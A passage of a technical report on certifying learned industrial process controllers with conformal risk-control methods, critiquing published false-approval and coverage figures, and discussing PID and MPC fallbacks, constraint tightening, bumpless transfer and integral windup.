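One remedy is to divide the permitted error probability equally among the candidates. *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for choosing among language-model policies, does this and also fixes the candidates and all settings before anyone looks at the calibration data. With ten candidates, 500 calibration controllers and a total error probability of 10%, each candidate gets 1%, and the margin becomes the 496th smallest score. Of 200 unsafe calibration controllers, 196 must then have a predicted risk of at least 0.95. With more than 50 candidates, 500 calibration controllers are too few for any approval.

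Another remedy is to select the calibration controllers in the same way as the candidate. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops guarantees that hold for a case given that it was selected. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the simplest version, in which one selection rule treats old and new cases alike and the new case is compared only with the old cases that the rule also selects. If a team submits only controllers whose reward beats the PID controller's, and 120 of the 500 calibration controllers also beat it, the margin is the 109th smallest of those 120 scores. If the team submits the best of ten controllers, the company can divide its 500 calibration controllers into 50 random batches of ten and calibrate on the best controller in each. The margin is then the 46th smallest of 50 scores, and it varies much more from one calibration set to another.

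### Labels near the failure limit

The guarantee applies to the measured label, which is sometimes wrong near the failure limit. For example, the controller at 6% is labeled "safe" about one time in five. Engineers can calculate how much such errors weaken the guarantee.

The labels come from fresh scenarios, so for any given controller the error in the label is independent of the predicted risk. Suppose all the unsafe controllers that the rule approves have a true failure rate of 6%. About 80% of them are labelled "unsafe", and the guarantee limits approved controllers with that label to 10% of all candidates. Approved unsafe controllers can therefore make up at most 10%/0.8, or 12.5%, of all candidates. If their true failure rate is just above 5%, only about 45% are labelled "unsafe", and the limit rises to about 22%. In practice, most unsafe controllers probably fail more often than in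 these examples, so their labels are more reliable.

Noise also affects the labels of good controllers. A controller that fails in 4% of scenarios is labeled "unsafe" about one time in ten. When that happens, its score is near 1 if the certifier correctly predicts a low risk. With 200 controllers with this failure rate in the calibration set, about 20 of the 49 scores that may exceed q would come from label errors, leaving about 29 for the certifier's real mistakes.

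*Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) notes that calibration on noisy labels no longer gives the right probability for the true label, and describes a correction for noise of a known kind. Such corrections usually assume that the noise is unrelated to the features given the true label, as *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) states for its own method. Here the noise depends strongly on the controller. An unsafe controller that fails in 20% of scenarios almost never gets the wrong label, while one that fails in 6% often does, and the features help tell the two apart.

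Running more scenarios reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 2,000 scenarios per controller, a controller with a 6% failure rate gets the label "safe" only about 3% of the time, but one with a rate just above 5% still gets it about half the time. A stricter label works better. If engineers call a controller "safe" only when it fails at most 16 times in 500 runs, any controller with a failure rate above 5% has at most a 5% chance of getting that label. The limit on false approvals then rises only from 10% to about 10.5%. However, many controllers with failure rates of 3 or 4% then count as unsafe, which makes approvals rarer.

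### What the record costs

The 152 rollouts cover only the search on one controller. Labelling 500 calibration controllers on 500 scenarios each takes 250,000 rollouts, and the searches that produce their features take another 76,000. If the 200 controllers for training the certifier need the same searches and labels, they add about 130,000, for a total of roughly 456,000. This may be practical on a fast simulator, but at an hour per run, the calibration labels alone would take a single machine more than 28 years.

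A company can spread the runs needed to build the record over many candidates. The 500-run direct test described earlier has a 97% chance of approving a controller with a 2% failure rate. Compared with that test, using the record saves 348 runs per candidate, which makes up for the runs used for the calibration labels after about 720 candidates and for all the runs used to build the record after about 1,300. A 153-run direct test takes practically as many runs as the search, so compared with that test, the record never saves enough runs to make up for building it. The 153-run test also limits the chance of approving any particular unsafe controller, whatever the other controllers are like, although it passes fewer good controllers than the 500-run test.

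A smaller calibration set needs fewer label rollouts. Jang and colleagues set a minimum of 50 controllers, which would need 25,000. But the probability that a new score exceeds the margin would then vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, three times as much as with 500 controllers.

The method is therefore most attractive to a company that trains hundreds of controllers with one fixed procedure, such as a vendor that retrains them for many similar machines. It is also attractive if the labels already exist because engineers tested every earlier controller directly. A mill with one machine and a handful of candidates should test them directly. It can choose a favourite by any method, including the certifier's prediction, as long as it then tests that controller on fresh scenarios. The test remains valid because the fresh runs did not influence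 the choice.

A company with a long log from only one safe controller can instead use *Conformal Policy Control*, which limits how far a new policy may depart from the safe one. Before rescaling, the new policy's probability of taking an action may be at most β times the safe policy's. The algorithm starts with a small β and raises it in steps. At each value, it reweights the recorded losses to estimate the limited policy's risk, and it keeps the last β that satisfies the risk limit. If the safe policy were a deterministic PID controller, it would give every other action zero probability, so the new policy could never act differently, whatever the value of β.

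If the labels recorded how earlier controllers performed on the real plant, the margin would include the simulator's errors as well as the certifier's, which no simulated test can achieve. Jang and colleagues take both features and labels from simulation, so their margin leaves out the simulator's errors. Plant labels would be slow to collect, since 500 runs of eight hours take 167 days of continuous production. They would also exist only for controllers already allowed to run the plant. A company could calibrate on those controllers, but the result would apply only to new candidates that had passed the same earlier check.

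## False approvals against coverage

The calibrated rule limits the joint rate, which is the share of all candidates that are both approved and unsafe. An operator who has just received an approved controller needs the conditional rate, which is the share of approved controllers that are unsafe. The conditional rate equals the joint rate divided by the deployment share.

### How a 10% limit can allow 25%

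Suppose a company submits 1,000 candidates to a procedure with α = 0.10, and the procedure approves 400. The guarantee allows 100 false approvals on average, so up to 25% of the 400 controllers that reach a plant may be unsafe.

| Deployment share | Largest unsafe share among approved controllers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% or less | 100% |

The guarantee is therefore weakest for approved controllers when approvals are rare. A joint limit suits a vendor that wants to cap the number of false approvals in a year, however many controllers it approves, but a mill that buys one approved controller needs a limit conditional on approval.

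Jang and colleagues prove a limit on the joint probability that a controller is deployed and fails, but they report a conditional rate, the fraction of deployed controllers that fail. The joint rate cannot exceed the conditional rate, so a reported rate below 10% implies a joint rate below 10%. A reported rate of 12% would not contradict their 10% guarantee, because the joint rate could still be below 10%.

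### Risk-adjusted e-values

Bai and Jin treat the two rates separately in their method, Selective Conformal Risk control with E-values (SCoRE). Let L be the loss from trusting a case, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ψ be 1 if the procedure trusts it and 0 if it abstains. They define

- marginal deployment risk = E[L·ψ]
- selective deployment risk = E[ΣL·ψ / max(1, Σψ)], with the sums taken over a batch of cases.

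If L is 1 for an unsafe controller and 0 for a safe one, the marginal risk is the joint rate. The selective risk is the fraction of a batch's approved controllers that are unsafe, averaged over batches, where a batch with no approvals counts as zero.

To control either risk, SCoRE gives each candidate a nonnegative number E, called a risk-adjusted e-value, for which the average of L·E is at most 1. A large E is therefore evidence of a small loss. For the marginal risk, the procedure approves a candidate if E is at least 1/α. This keeps the marginal risk at or below α because α·E is at least 1 whenever the procedure approves, so L·ψ is never more than α·L·E, whose average is at most α.

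With 500 calibration controllers, the e-value comes from these steps:

1. Rank the 500 calibration controllers and the candidate by predicted risk.
2. Add up the losses of all controllers whose predicted risk is at or below a threshold t. Set t as high as possible while this total stays at or below 501·α.
3. If the candidate's predicted risk is above t, its E is zero. Otherwise, E is 501 divided by the total.

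The product L·E for the candidate is then 501 times its share of the total loss. The shares add up to 1, so if the 501 controllers are exchangeable, the average of L·E is 1, or less if the total loss is sometimes zero. Nobody knows the candidate's loss yet, so SCoRE tries every value between 0 and 1 and keeps the smallest E.

If the loss L is a controller's measured failure rate instead of a yes-or-no label, the marginal risk is the probability that the procedure approves a controller and a random contract run then fails. The first of the two guarantees that Jang and colleagues state is about this probability, but their proof does not establish that guarantee. SCoRE would limit the probability to 5% by approving a candidate only if the failure rates of all calibration controllers with the same or lower predicted risk add up to at most 24.05, since (1 + 24.05)/501 = 0.05.

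### Selecting controllers with a conformal p-value

With yes-or-no labels, SCoRE's marginal version gives the same answers as conformal selection, a method that Jin and Candès published in 2023. Let N be the number of unsafe calibration controllers whose predicted risk is the same as the candidate's or lower. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + N)/(n + 1),

and the procedure approves the candidate if p is at most α. With n = 500 and α = 0.10, a candidate with N = 49 has p = 50/501, or 0.0998, and gets approval. One with N = 50 has p = 0.1018 and does not. This is the earlier rule of approving below the 50th lowest predicted risk among unsafe calibration controllers, written as a test.

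Conformal selection approves every candidate that Jang and colleagues' rule approves, usually along with many others, and has the same joint guarantee. Let u be the 50th lowest predicted risk among the unsafe calibration controllers. Jang and colleagues' rule requires p̂ + q ≤ 0.05 with a margin q of 1 − u, which is equivalent to p̂ ≤ u − 0.95. Conformal selection requires only p̂ < u.

| u | Jang and colleagues approve | Conformal selection approves |
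|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | up to 0.04 | below 0.99 |
| 0.97 | up to 0.02 | below 0.97 |
| 0.60 | nothing | below 0.60 |
| 0.10 | nothing | below 0.10 |

In the last two rows, the margin is too wide for Jang and colleagues' rule to approve anything, but conformal selection still can.

The first two rows show the drawback. With an excellent certifier, conformal selection would approve a candidate with a predicted risk of 0.90, because the 10% limit still has room for it. If 60% of candidates are safe and all of them pass, unsafe controllers can make up about 10% of all candidates and one in seven of those approved. Engineers can prevent this by also requiring a predicted risk of at most 0.05. This condition only removes approvals, so the joint guarantee still holds, and the combined rule still approves everything Jang and colleagues' rule would.

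Bai and Jin also adapt the count to a known change in the mix of candidates. Suppose half of the 500 calibration controllers use large neural networks, and the ratio of large to small networks will double among future candidates. Each large-network controller then gets twice the weight, both in N and in the total that replaces 501. This works only if controllers with the same features are equally likely to be unsafe in the old mix and the new one. If engineers have to estimate the weights, the guarantee is only approximate and improves as the record grows.

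### A stricter count for a batch

Controlling selective risk requires a stricter test when only a few candidates pass. For m candidates with yes-or-no labels, conformal selection uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It finds the largest k for which at least k candidates have p-values of at most α·k/m, and approves those candidates. The table gives an example with 20 candidates, 500 calibration controllers and α = 0.10.

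| Candidates approved | Largest p-value allowed | Largest N allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 49 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 1 |

With eight approvals, the deployment share is 40%, so the p-value limit is 10% of that, or 4%. The test removes the gap between the two rates by tightening the joint limit as the deployment share falls. For losses between 0 and 1, SCoRE applies the same idea to e-values, and each of k approvals needs an e-value of at least m/(α·k).

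A mill with one candidate gains nothing from this. Bai and Jin note that the two risks are equal when m = 1, since a batch of one contains either no approvals or one. Because empty batches count as zero, the selective risk can also be low when most approved controllers are unsafe. If nine batches in ten have no approvals and the tenth has one, of an unsafe controller, the selective risk is 10%, although every approved controller is unsafe. In large batches with many approvals, the selective risk is close to the conditional rate.

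Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on drug candidates, predicted lengths of stay in intensive care, and radiology reports drafted by a model, but never on controllers. The radiology test used only 100 calibration cases, and the average risk stayed close to the chosen limits over 100 random splits of the data. In simulations, methods based on general concentration inequalities also kept within the limits but approved far fewer cases than SCoRE.

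For a given limit on marginal risk, ranking controllers by expected loss divided by expected reward, lowest first, earns the most. A controller with a 4% risk and savings of 4 would come before one with a 2% risk and savings of 1. A mill that does not want larger savings to justify a greater risk should rank by risk alone. In the real data, the two rankings gave similar results.

### The results of DEPLOY-RL

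Jang and colleagues compare their method with 14 others on simulations of the paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process. Five of the 14 include a certification step. The table gives averages over the two plants. Coverage is the share of candidates that get either "deploy" or "no-deploy".

| Certification method | False approvals | Coverage | False approvals at 85% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
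| DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% | 4.8% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 8.6% | 79.8% | 8.2% |
| Search for likely failures | 9.2% | 81.4% | 8.8% |
| Search for the worst case | 10.4% | 76.2% | not reported |
| Grid of scenarios | 13.0% | 77.0% | not reported |
| Straddle search | not reported | not reported | 7.2% |

In the headline comparison, DEPLOY-RL has about half as many false approvals as the ensemble, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 3.3 to 5.1 percentage points. The main results leave out straddle, which did better than the ensemble at 85% coverage. Compared with straddle, DEPLOY-RL reduces false approvals by a third. The range Jang and colleagues give for the other methods at 85% coverage also leaves out straddle, since it starts at 8.2% and straddle's rate is 7.2%.

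The other nine methods are conventional controllers and algorithms for training learned ones. They have no certification step, yet each has a coverage figure, such as 97.2% for the standard training algorithm PPO. Jang and colleagues do not explain what it would mean for a training algorithm to abstain, so these comparisons are hard to interpret.

On the paper machine, 3.7% of approved controllers were unsafe, at 89.8% coverage. On the Tennessee Eastman process, 5.1% were unsafe, at 87.2% coverage. Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to the paper machine's smoother dynamics and the chemical plant's varied disturbances. They claim that only their method achieves under 5% false approvals and over 85% coverage, which is true on average but not for the chemical plant. For individual plants, they use a false-approval target of 6%.

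"Deploy, No-Deploy or Abstain" does not state how many controllers were tested. If four out of 100 approved controllers were unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe share would run from about 1% to 10%.

The ablations, in which the researchers remove one part of the method at a time, suggest that abstention matters most.

| Version | False approvals |
|---|---|
| Full method | 4.4% |
| Without the contract weight in the search | 8.2% |
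| Without the active search | 12.0% |
| Without abstention | 16.4% |

In the last row, removing abstention raised the unsafe share of approvals from 4.4% to 16.4%. If removing abstention means also approving controllers in the band below a predicted risk of 0.05, more than 16.4% of those added controllers must have been unsafe, so the certifier's low predictions for them were not reliable probabilities. Jang and colleagues do not report coverage for the reduced versions, so some of the differences may come from approving more or fewer controllers.

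### What the coverage figure hides

In most work on selective prediction, coverage means the share of cases that a system accepts. Jang and colleagues also count rejections. A rule that rejected every candidate would therefore have 100% coverage and no false approvals. It would never put a learned controller on a plant, but it would meet their target of under 5% false approvals and over 85% coverage.

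The paper does not report the deployment share, and very different systems fit its two main figures. The two invented systems below each have 1,000 candidates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 750 | 250 |
| No-deploy | 136 | 636 |
| Abstain | 114 | 114 |
| Unsafe among deployed | 33 | 11 |
| Coverage | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| False approvals among deployed | 4.4% | 4.4% |

System A deploys three times as many learned controllers as System B. System B may be rejecting hundreds of good ones, or it may have received worse candidates.

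Jang and colleagues also report a fallback burden, the percentage of runs in which the PID controller or MPC takes over. It is 11.4% for DEPLOY-RL, and for every method with both figures it equals exactly 100% minus coverage. This would be correct if no candidate had been rejected, because the fallback also runs the plant after a "no-deploy" decision. DEPLOY-RL's deployment share would then be 88.6%.

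The ablation without abstention makes this unlikely. If removing abstention changed only the answers for the 11.4% of candidates on which the full method abstains, the unsafe share could rise from 4.4% to 16.4% only if the deployment share was at most about 79%. That limit assumes that all of those candidates were unsafe and approved. If all were approved but only half were unsafe, the deployment share was about 32%. The limit is rough, because the figures are averages over two plants with error margins of about one point. It still suggests that the fallback burden leaves out rejections and that the fallback would run in place of at least a fifth of the candidates.

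### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows how the unsafe share of approved controllers changes as a procedure approves more of them. To draw it, engineers rank tested controllers by predicted risk, approve them one at a time from the lowest, and plot the unsafe share against the deployment share. Suppose there are ten controllers and those ranked 5, 8, 9 and 10 are unsafe.

| Approved | Unsafe share of approved | False approvals as a share of all ten |
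|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% |
| 7 | 14% | 10% |
| 8 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |

The joint rate never falls as approvals increase, but the conditional rate falls between five and seven approvals. With a useful certifier and many controllers, the conditional rate should generally rise with the number of approvals.

In three of the results at 85% coverage, higher coverage went with fewer false approvals. Raising the ensemble's coverage from 79.8% to 85% lowered its false approvals from 8.6% to 8.2%, and false approvals for the search for likely failures fell by the same amount when its coverage rose. Lowering DEPLOY-RL's coverage from 88.6% to 85% raised its false approvals from 4.4% to 4.8%. These 0.4-point changes are smaller than the error margins, so they may be due to chance. Another possible reason is that coverage includes rejections, so a method can raise it by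 rejecting more candidates, which adds no false approvals.

Jang and colleagues also summarise each curve by its area, 0.94 for DEPLOY-RL and 0.86 for the ensemble, and treat higher values as better. If the curves showed unsafe shares, a lower area would be better, so they must have plotted something else, which they do not define. An operator would learn more from the curve itself, because a plant uses only one point on it.

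### One certificate for risk, acceptance and usefulness

Engineers who choose a threshold by looking at a measured curve will tend to pick one where the unsafe share is low by luck. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, correct for this choice and certify three quantities at once. For a system that accepts some cases and abstains on the rest, these are

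- the selected risk, which is the average loss among accepted cases
- the acceptance probability, called the deployment share here
- the utility, which is the value gained from accepted cases minus the cost of abstentions.

Low risk alone is not enough, because a procedure can achieve it by approving almost nothing. Suppose a safe approval has a utility of 5 and an abstention has a utility of −1. A procedure that approves 10% of candidates, all of them safe, has an average utility of 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4 per candidate, while one that approves 50%, all of them safe, averages 2.

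Engineers fix a list of m candidate thresholds, a risk limit α, a minimum acceptance probability and a failure probability δ. They use a separate set of labelled cases to compute bounds on risk, acceptance probability and utility at each threshold. The procedure discards thresholds whose bounds don't meet the risk limit or the minimum acceptance probability, and returns the remaining one with the highest lower bound on utility. If none remains, it returns "INFEASIBLE". With probability at least 1 − δ, any threshold it returns meets both requirements. This guarantee covers the particular calibration set the company has, and it limits the conditional rate even for a mill with a single candidate.

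The certificate requires many cases. The number of labelled cases n must be at least

32·ln(32m/δ)/(minimum acceptance probability).

With ten thresholds, δ = 0.05 and a minimum acceptance of 40%, this comes to 702 controllers, more than Jang and colleagues' 500. Even one threshold would need 517. The risk bound also limits how many approved controllers can be unsafe. Suppose a company has 1,000 labelled controllers and one of ten thresholds approves 500 of them. To certify an unsafe share of at most 10%, the procedure allows at most 12 unsafe controllers among those 500 (an observed share of 2.4%).

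For yes-or-no labels, the Clopper–Pearson bound is less demanding. If the company had fixed one threshold beforehand, it could find up to 38 unsafe controllers among the 500 and still conclude with 95% confidence that the unsafe share is at most 10%. Dividing the error level among ten thresholds would lower that limit to about 32. Yu and Liu's method is more useful for losses on a continuous scale, and they acknowledge that simpler bounds on risk alone can be tighter.

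In a synthetic test of 480 runs, 330 ended in "INFEASIBLE" and the other 150 produced certificates, none of which proved wrong. On one image dataset, the method could certify an acceptance rate 22 percentage points higher than a standard alternative could, but on another it did worse. Yu and Liu did not test any controllers. Their proof also assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population. This is a stronger condition than exchangeability, and a hand-picked grid of training settings does not satisfy it.

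### Part of a new controller instead of all or none

An approval decision covers a whole controller, so a mill may reject an otherwise good one because it sometimes acts dangerously. The method in *Conformal Policy Control* lets the mill use part of such a controller. It caps the probability of each action at β times its probability under the safe controller, then rescales the probabilities.

Suppose that before each production batch, a controller can leave a set point alone, make a small change or make a large one. Large changes break a limit 30% of the time, and the other two actions never do.

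| β | Leave alone | Small change | Large change | Decisions that break a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 or less (safe controller) | 70% | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 6 or more (new controller) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 18% |

With a limit of 8%, an approval test should reject the new controller. At β = 1, the mill could still use it in part and make small changes far more often than before. The algorithm might stop at a lower β, because its estimate of the last column includes an allowance for the next, unknown loss.

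The guarantee is that the average loss is at most α + max(α, B − α)·s, where B is the largest possible loss and s is the instability, measured as the average relative change in β when one recorded case replaces another. With α = 0.08, B = 1 and s = 0.02, the bound is 9.8%. The theorem assumes exact weights for the recorded cases, which require too much computation, so the experiments use approximations.

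The method also assumes that the safe controller already meets the risk limit. It requires both controllers to choose actions at random with known probabilities, which a PID controller does not do. In the experiments, the method kept risk near the chosen limit when selecting training data and designing molecular sequences. In the sequence test, more than 80% of the designs were infeasible without the method. A loose limit slightly improved the best results in that test because fewer trials were wasted. None of the experiments involved an industrial plant, where engineers would have to test the blend of the two controllers as a new controller.

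### What an operator should ask to see

The most useful report is a table of counts from controllers that played no part in training or calibration. This one is invented.

| | Deploy | Abstain | No-deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 385 | 150 | 65 |
| Unsafe | 15 | 85 | 300 |

The operator can work out every rate discussed here from these six numbers. The deployment share is 40% and coverage is 76.5%. False approvals make up 1.5% of all candidates and 3.75% of approved ones, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate among approved candidates is about 5.7%. The table also shows that 65 of the 600 safe controllers were rejected, a loss that false-approval rates don't measure.

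The operator should ask for a separate table for each plant. It should also ask for the failure rates of the 15 unsafe controllers that the procedure approved, because a controller that fails in 6% of scenarios is a much smaller problem than one that fails in 60%. The supplier should disclose how many candidates it trained for each one it submitted, and whether it fixed the threshold before seeing these results. Any comparison with other procedures should use the same candidates and the same deployment share.

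## The PID or MPC fallback and the transfer to it

In that invented table, 600 of the 1,000 candidates do not get approval, and the fallback runs the plant in their place. Withholding approval protects the plant only if the fallback is safer than the controller it replaces, and the published evidence on this point is weak.

### Whether the fallback would pass the same test

Jang and colleagues' main results, averaged over the paper machine and the chemical plant, include four conventional controllers. Two are cautious versions of MPC. Robust MPC accounts for a bounded error in its model, while chance-constrained MPC allows a small, fixed probability of breaking a limit.

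| Controller | False approvals | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 22.3% | 94.1% |
| MPC | 18.7% | 93.2% |
| Chance-constrained MPC | 14.6% | 82.3% |
| Robust MPC | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| Learned controllers approved by DEPLOY-RL | 4.4% | 88.6% |

The 4.4% is a share of approved controllers, but a PID controller with fixed gains is a single controller, which is either safe or unsafe. Jang and colleagues do not explain what the percentages in the first four rows are shares of. If the PID controller failed in 22.3% of runs, all four conventional controllers exceed the contract's 5% failure limit, even robust MPC by more than a factor of two. If instead 22.3% of PID tunings were unsafe, most tunings are acceptable, and a plant only has to check whether its own tuning is one of them.

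If the figures are shares of failed runs, the contract can make the plant less safe. The procedure should reject a learned controller that fails in 8% of runs, because that rate exceeds the limit. The plant would then use the fallback, a robust MPC that fails in 11.2% of runs.

Engineers can check the fallback with the 500-run direct test, which allows at most 16 failures. They can also run the learned controller in the same scenarios to compare the two. Suppose both controllers fail in 15 scenarios, only the learned one fails in 10 others, and only the fallback fails in another 30. If the two were equally reliable, the probability of a split at least this favourable to the learned controller would be about 0.1%.

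The learned controller is therefore almost certainly safer than the fallback. But the three-answer test would abstain on the learned controller, which had 25 failures in 500 runs, and reject the fallback, which had 45. The engineers should repair the fallback or restrict the plant to easier conditions.

Sarhadi describes another acceptance test that suits a fallback, in which experienced control engineers double a loop's gain (a 6 dB increase) and check that the loop stays stable. A fallback that fails this test has little protection if the plant responds more strongly than its model predicts.

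Averaging over all contract scenarios can also make a fallback look better than it is. The fallback takes over mainly where the learned controller is doing badly, and those scenarios may be hard for any controller. If the fallback fails in 5% of all scenarios but in 40% of those where it has to take over, the 40% is the better measure of the protection it gives.

### What each kind of fallback depends on

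A PID loop needs one measurement, one valve and three gains. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, point out that a PI controller, which has no derivative term, makes no prediction, and that the derivative term only extends the current trend in a straight line. A PID loop has no process model to go out of date, although gains that suit one operating condition may be wrong for another. Åström and Murray also cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. Most plants therefore already have a PID fallback that their operators understand.

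PID's formula contains no limits on the output, so a PID controller may bring moisture back to target but overshoot the limit on the way. Separate PID loops can also work against each other when one input affects several outputs. MPC handles both problems, but it needs an adequate model, an estimate of the plant's current state and an optimiser that finishes before the next control step. The last requirement is easy to meet on a paper machine with one-minute steps and harder on a fast pressure loop.

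The optimisation can also have no solution, and this is most likely in an emergency. Suppose the learned controller has left moisture 1.8 points above target, the limit is 1.5 points, and steam takes three minutes to take effect. No input can satisfy the limit during those three minutes, so an MPC that treats the limit as absolute has no action to return. Designers usually avoid this by softening the limit on the output. The MPC may then exceed the limit by an amount s, but a penalty ρ·s² is added to the objective it minimises. A large ρ keeps the violation as small and brief as possible. Limits on the valve have to stay absolute because a valve cannot open beyond 100%.

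Neither kind of fallback helps if the fault is in a sensor it shares with the learned controller. If the moisture sensor reads one point too low, the PID loop's integral term brings the reading to target and leaves the sheet one point too wet. An MPC that uses the same sensor would have the same error. A PID loop is less exposed to sensor faults because it uses fewer sensors. The learned controller on the simulated paper machine may use all 18, and a fault in any of the other 17 would not affect a fallback that uses only the moisture reading. The plant needs a second instrument or a laboratory sample to check the shared sensor.

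### PID and MPC on a distillation column

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, compares PID and MPC directly on a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by repeated boiling and condensing. The controllers have to hold the purity of the top and bottom products. The study mainly concerns a language model that chooses set points, but it first measures how well PID and MPC do without one. The error is the absolute deviation in purity, added up over a one-hour simulation, so a deviation of 0.01 in mole fraction that lasts ten minutes adds 0.1.

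| Disturbance | PID | Linear MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Feed flow up 20% | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Feed flow down 20% | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Feed composition up 10% | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Feed composition down 10% | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Aggregate, including a change of set point | 0.836 | 0.122 |

The PID tuning was a fair baseline, since it outperformed the next best of several candidates by 29%. MPC still had a lower error than PID in every scenario, and reduced it most, by far, after changes in feed flow.

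These results come from the column's normal operating point, and both controllers had trouble away from it. The fixed PID gains did not work well with 20% more or less feed. For the MPC, Rosenthal tried multiplying the penalty on moving the inputs by factors from 1 to 1,000. The factor that did best at the normal point performed very badly elsewhere. Rosenthal's chosen compromise, a factor of 100, still failed at low feed with a low share of the lighter component.

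In that region, the two inputs have almost the same effect on the products. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest effect that a combined input change of a given size can have, rises from 150 to 6,800 across the operating range. To correct one purity without disturbing the other, the controller then has to make large, opposing changes to the inputs, and a small model error sends these changes in the wrong direction.

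A fallback often takes over under unusual conditions, so engineers choosing its tuning should give more weight to results in stress scenarios than to the result at the normal operating point. They could also store several tunings and select one by feed rate, though Rosenthal did not test this. The summed errors in the table do not measure how often each controller would fail under a contract.

Where the learned controller only chooses set points, the fallback may only need to restore the operator's set points. After a 20% rise in feed, the median error was 1.02 when the language model supervised the PID loops and 0.33 when the same loops had fixed set points. The fixed set points also did better in the other three disturbances.

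### Constraint tightening

An MPC that plans right up to a limit will cross it whenever its prediction is slightly wrong. Constraint tightening prevents this by giving the optimiser a stricter limit than the real one. With the 15% tightening that Jang and colleagues use, a moisture limit of 1.5 points becomes 1.275, which leaves 0.225 points for prediction errors.

Whether this is enough depends on how errors accumulate during the dead time. In Spielberg and colleagues' one-line model of a paper machine, a deviation shrinks to 0.6 of its size each minute. If an unpredicted disturbance adds at most w points a minute, the prediction for k minutes ahead can be wrong by

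w·(1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6^(k − 1)),

which never exceeds 2.5w. The margin of 0.225 covers every horizon if w is at most 0.09. With w = 0.15, the error can reach 0.24 after only two minutes, and the real limit is no longer safe. Jang and colleagues do not explain how they chose 15%, so another plant should calculate its own margin from measured prediction errors.

Rosenthal's column had no margin between the target for top-product purity and the upper safety limit. Both were 0.99, and after most disturbances the MPC settled between 0.00004 and 0.0006 above them. This excess accounted for 534 of the 590 interventions by the study's safety gate. Rosenthal proposes setting the target below the limit by about this settling error, a margin that is much smaller than 15% and is based on measurements.

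With a wider margin, the mill has to keep moisture further from the limit and gives up some of the savings from wetter paper. The optimiser also has fewer allowed solutions, so it fails to find one more often. Robust MPC had the lowest coverage of any controller in Jang and colleagues' table, possibly because it often failed in this way.

### From MPC to PID to shutdown

Since an MPC can fail too, a plant can arrange its fallbacks in a chain. The learned controller hands over to the MPC, the MPC hands over to PID loops if its optimiser returns no usable answer in time, and the independent safety system shuts the plant down if the PID loops cannot keep it under control. Each fallback depends on less than the one before. The MPC does not need the neural network, the PID loops do not need a model or an optimiser, and the shutdown system has its own sensors and valves.

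Many plants already have most of this chain because their MPC sends set points to PID loops. If the MPC stops, the loops continue with the last set points. Those set points may have contributed to the problem, so the PID stage should start from stored set points that engineers have tested.

Extra fallback stages add less protection when they share causes of failure. Suppose the MPC fails in 10% of takeovers and a PID loop fails in 20%. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 2% of takeovers. But if half of the MPC's failures come from a stuck steam valve that also makes the PID loop fail, both fail in that 5% of takeovers and in a fifth of the other 5%, for a total of 6%. Each stage also takes time. If the MPC runs for ten minutes without bringing the plant under control, the PID loop starts from a worse state than if it had taken over at once.

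### Starting a PI controller without a jump

Bumpless transfer sets up the new controller so that its first output equals the last output of the old one. Suppose the learned controller has a steam valve at 62% open. The fallback is a PI controller for steam pressure with a gain of 2, and the pressure is 1.5 units below its set point. The controller's output is

u = 2·e + I,

where I is the integral term. The proportional part is 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the fallback has to start with I = 62 − 3 = 59. If I were still 40 from the last time the fallback ran, the output would be 43, and the valve would close by 19 percentage points in a single step. After a bumpless start, the controller moves the valve gradually. With an integral gain of 0.2 per minute, the integral term rises by 0.3 points in the first minute.

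The fallback can make this calculation at the moment of transfer or continuously while it waits. The PID block in MathWorks' simulation software has a tracking mode that adjusts the integral term so that the block's output follows the signal driving the plant. *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a set of course notes, includes the same feature in a Python controller.

Another version calculates only the change in output:

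u(now) = u(before) + Kp·(e(now) − e(before)) + Ki·e(now)·Δt.

If u(before) is the measured valve position, the output automatically starts from the right place. The stored previous error must also be up to date. If it is zero when the real error is 1.5, the controller responds as if the error had just jumped by 1.5 and opens the valve by an extra 3 points.

A new set point can cause a jump even when the integral term is right. If the fallback takes over with the valve at 62% and an operator then raises the set point by 5 units, the proportional part immediately opens the valve by 10 percentage points. *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer*, another set of course notes, removes the set point from the proportional part, so a set-point change acts only through the integral term.

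### Windup on standby

Integral windup is the growth of the integral term while the controller's output has no effect on the plant. A fallback on standby is highly prone to it. Suppose the learned controller holds the pressure 1.5 units below the fallback's set point for an eight-hour run. Unless something stops it, the fallback's integral term grows by 0.2 × 1.5 × 480 = 144 points, from 59 to 203. When the fallback takes over, it opens the valve fully. If the pressure then rises to 1.5 units above the set point and stays there, the integral term takes more than five hours to fall far enough for the valve to begin closing.

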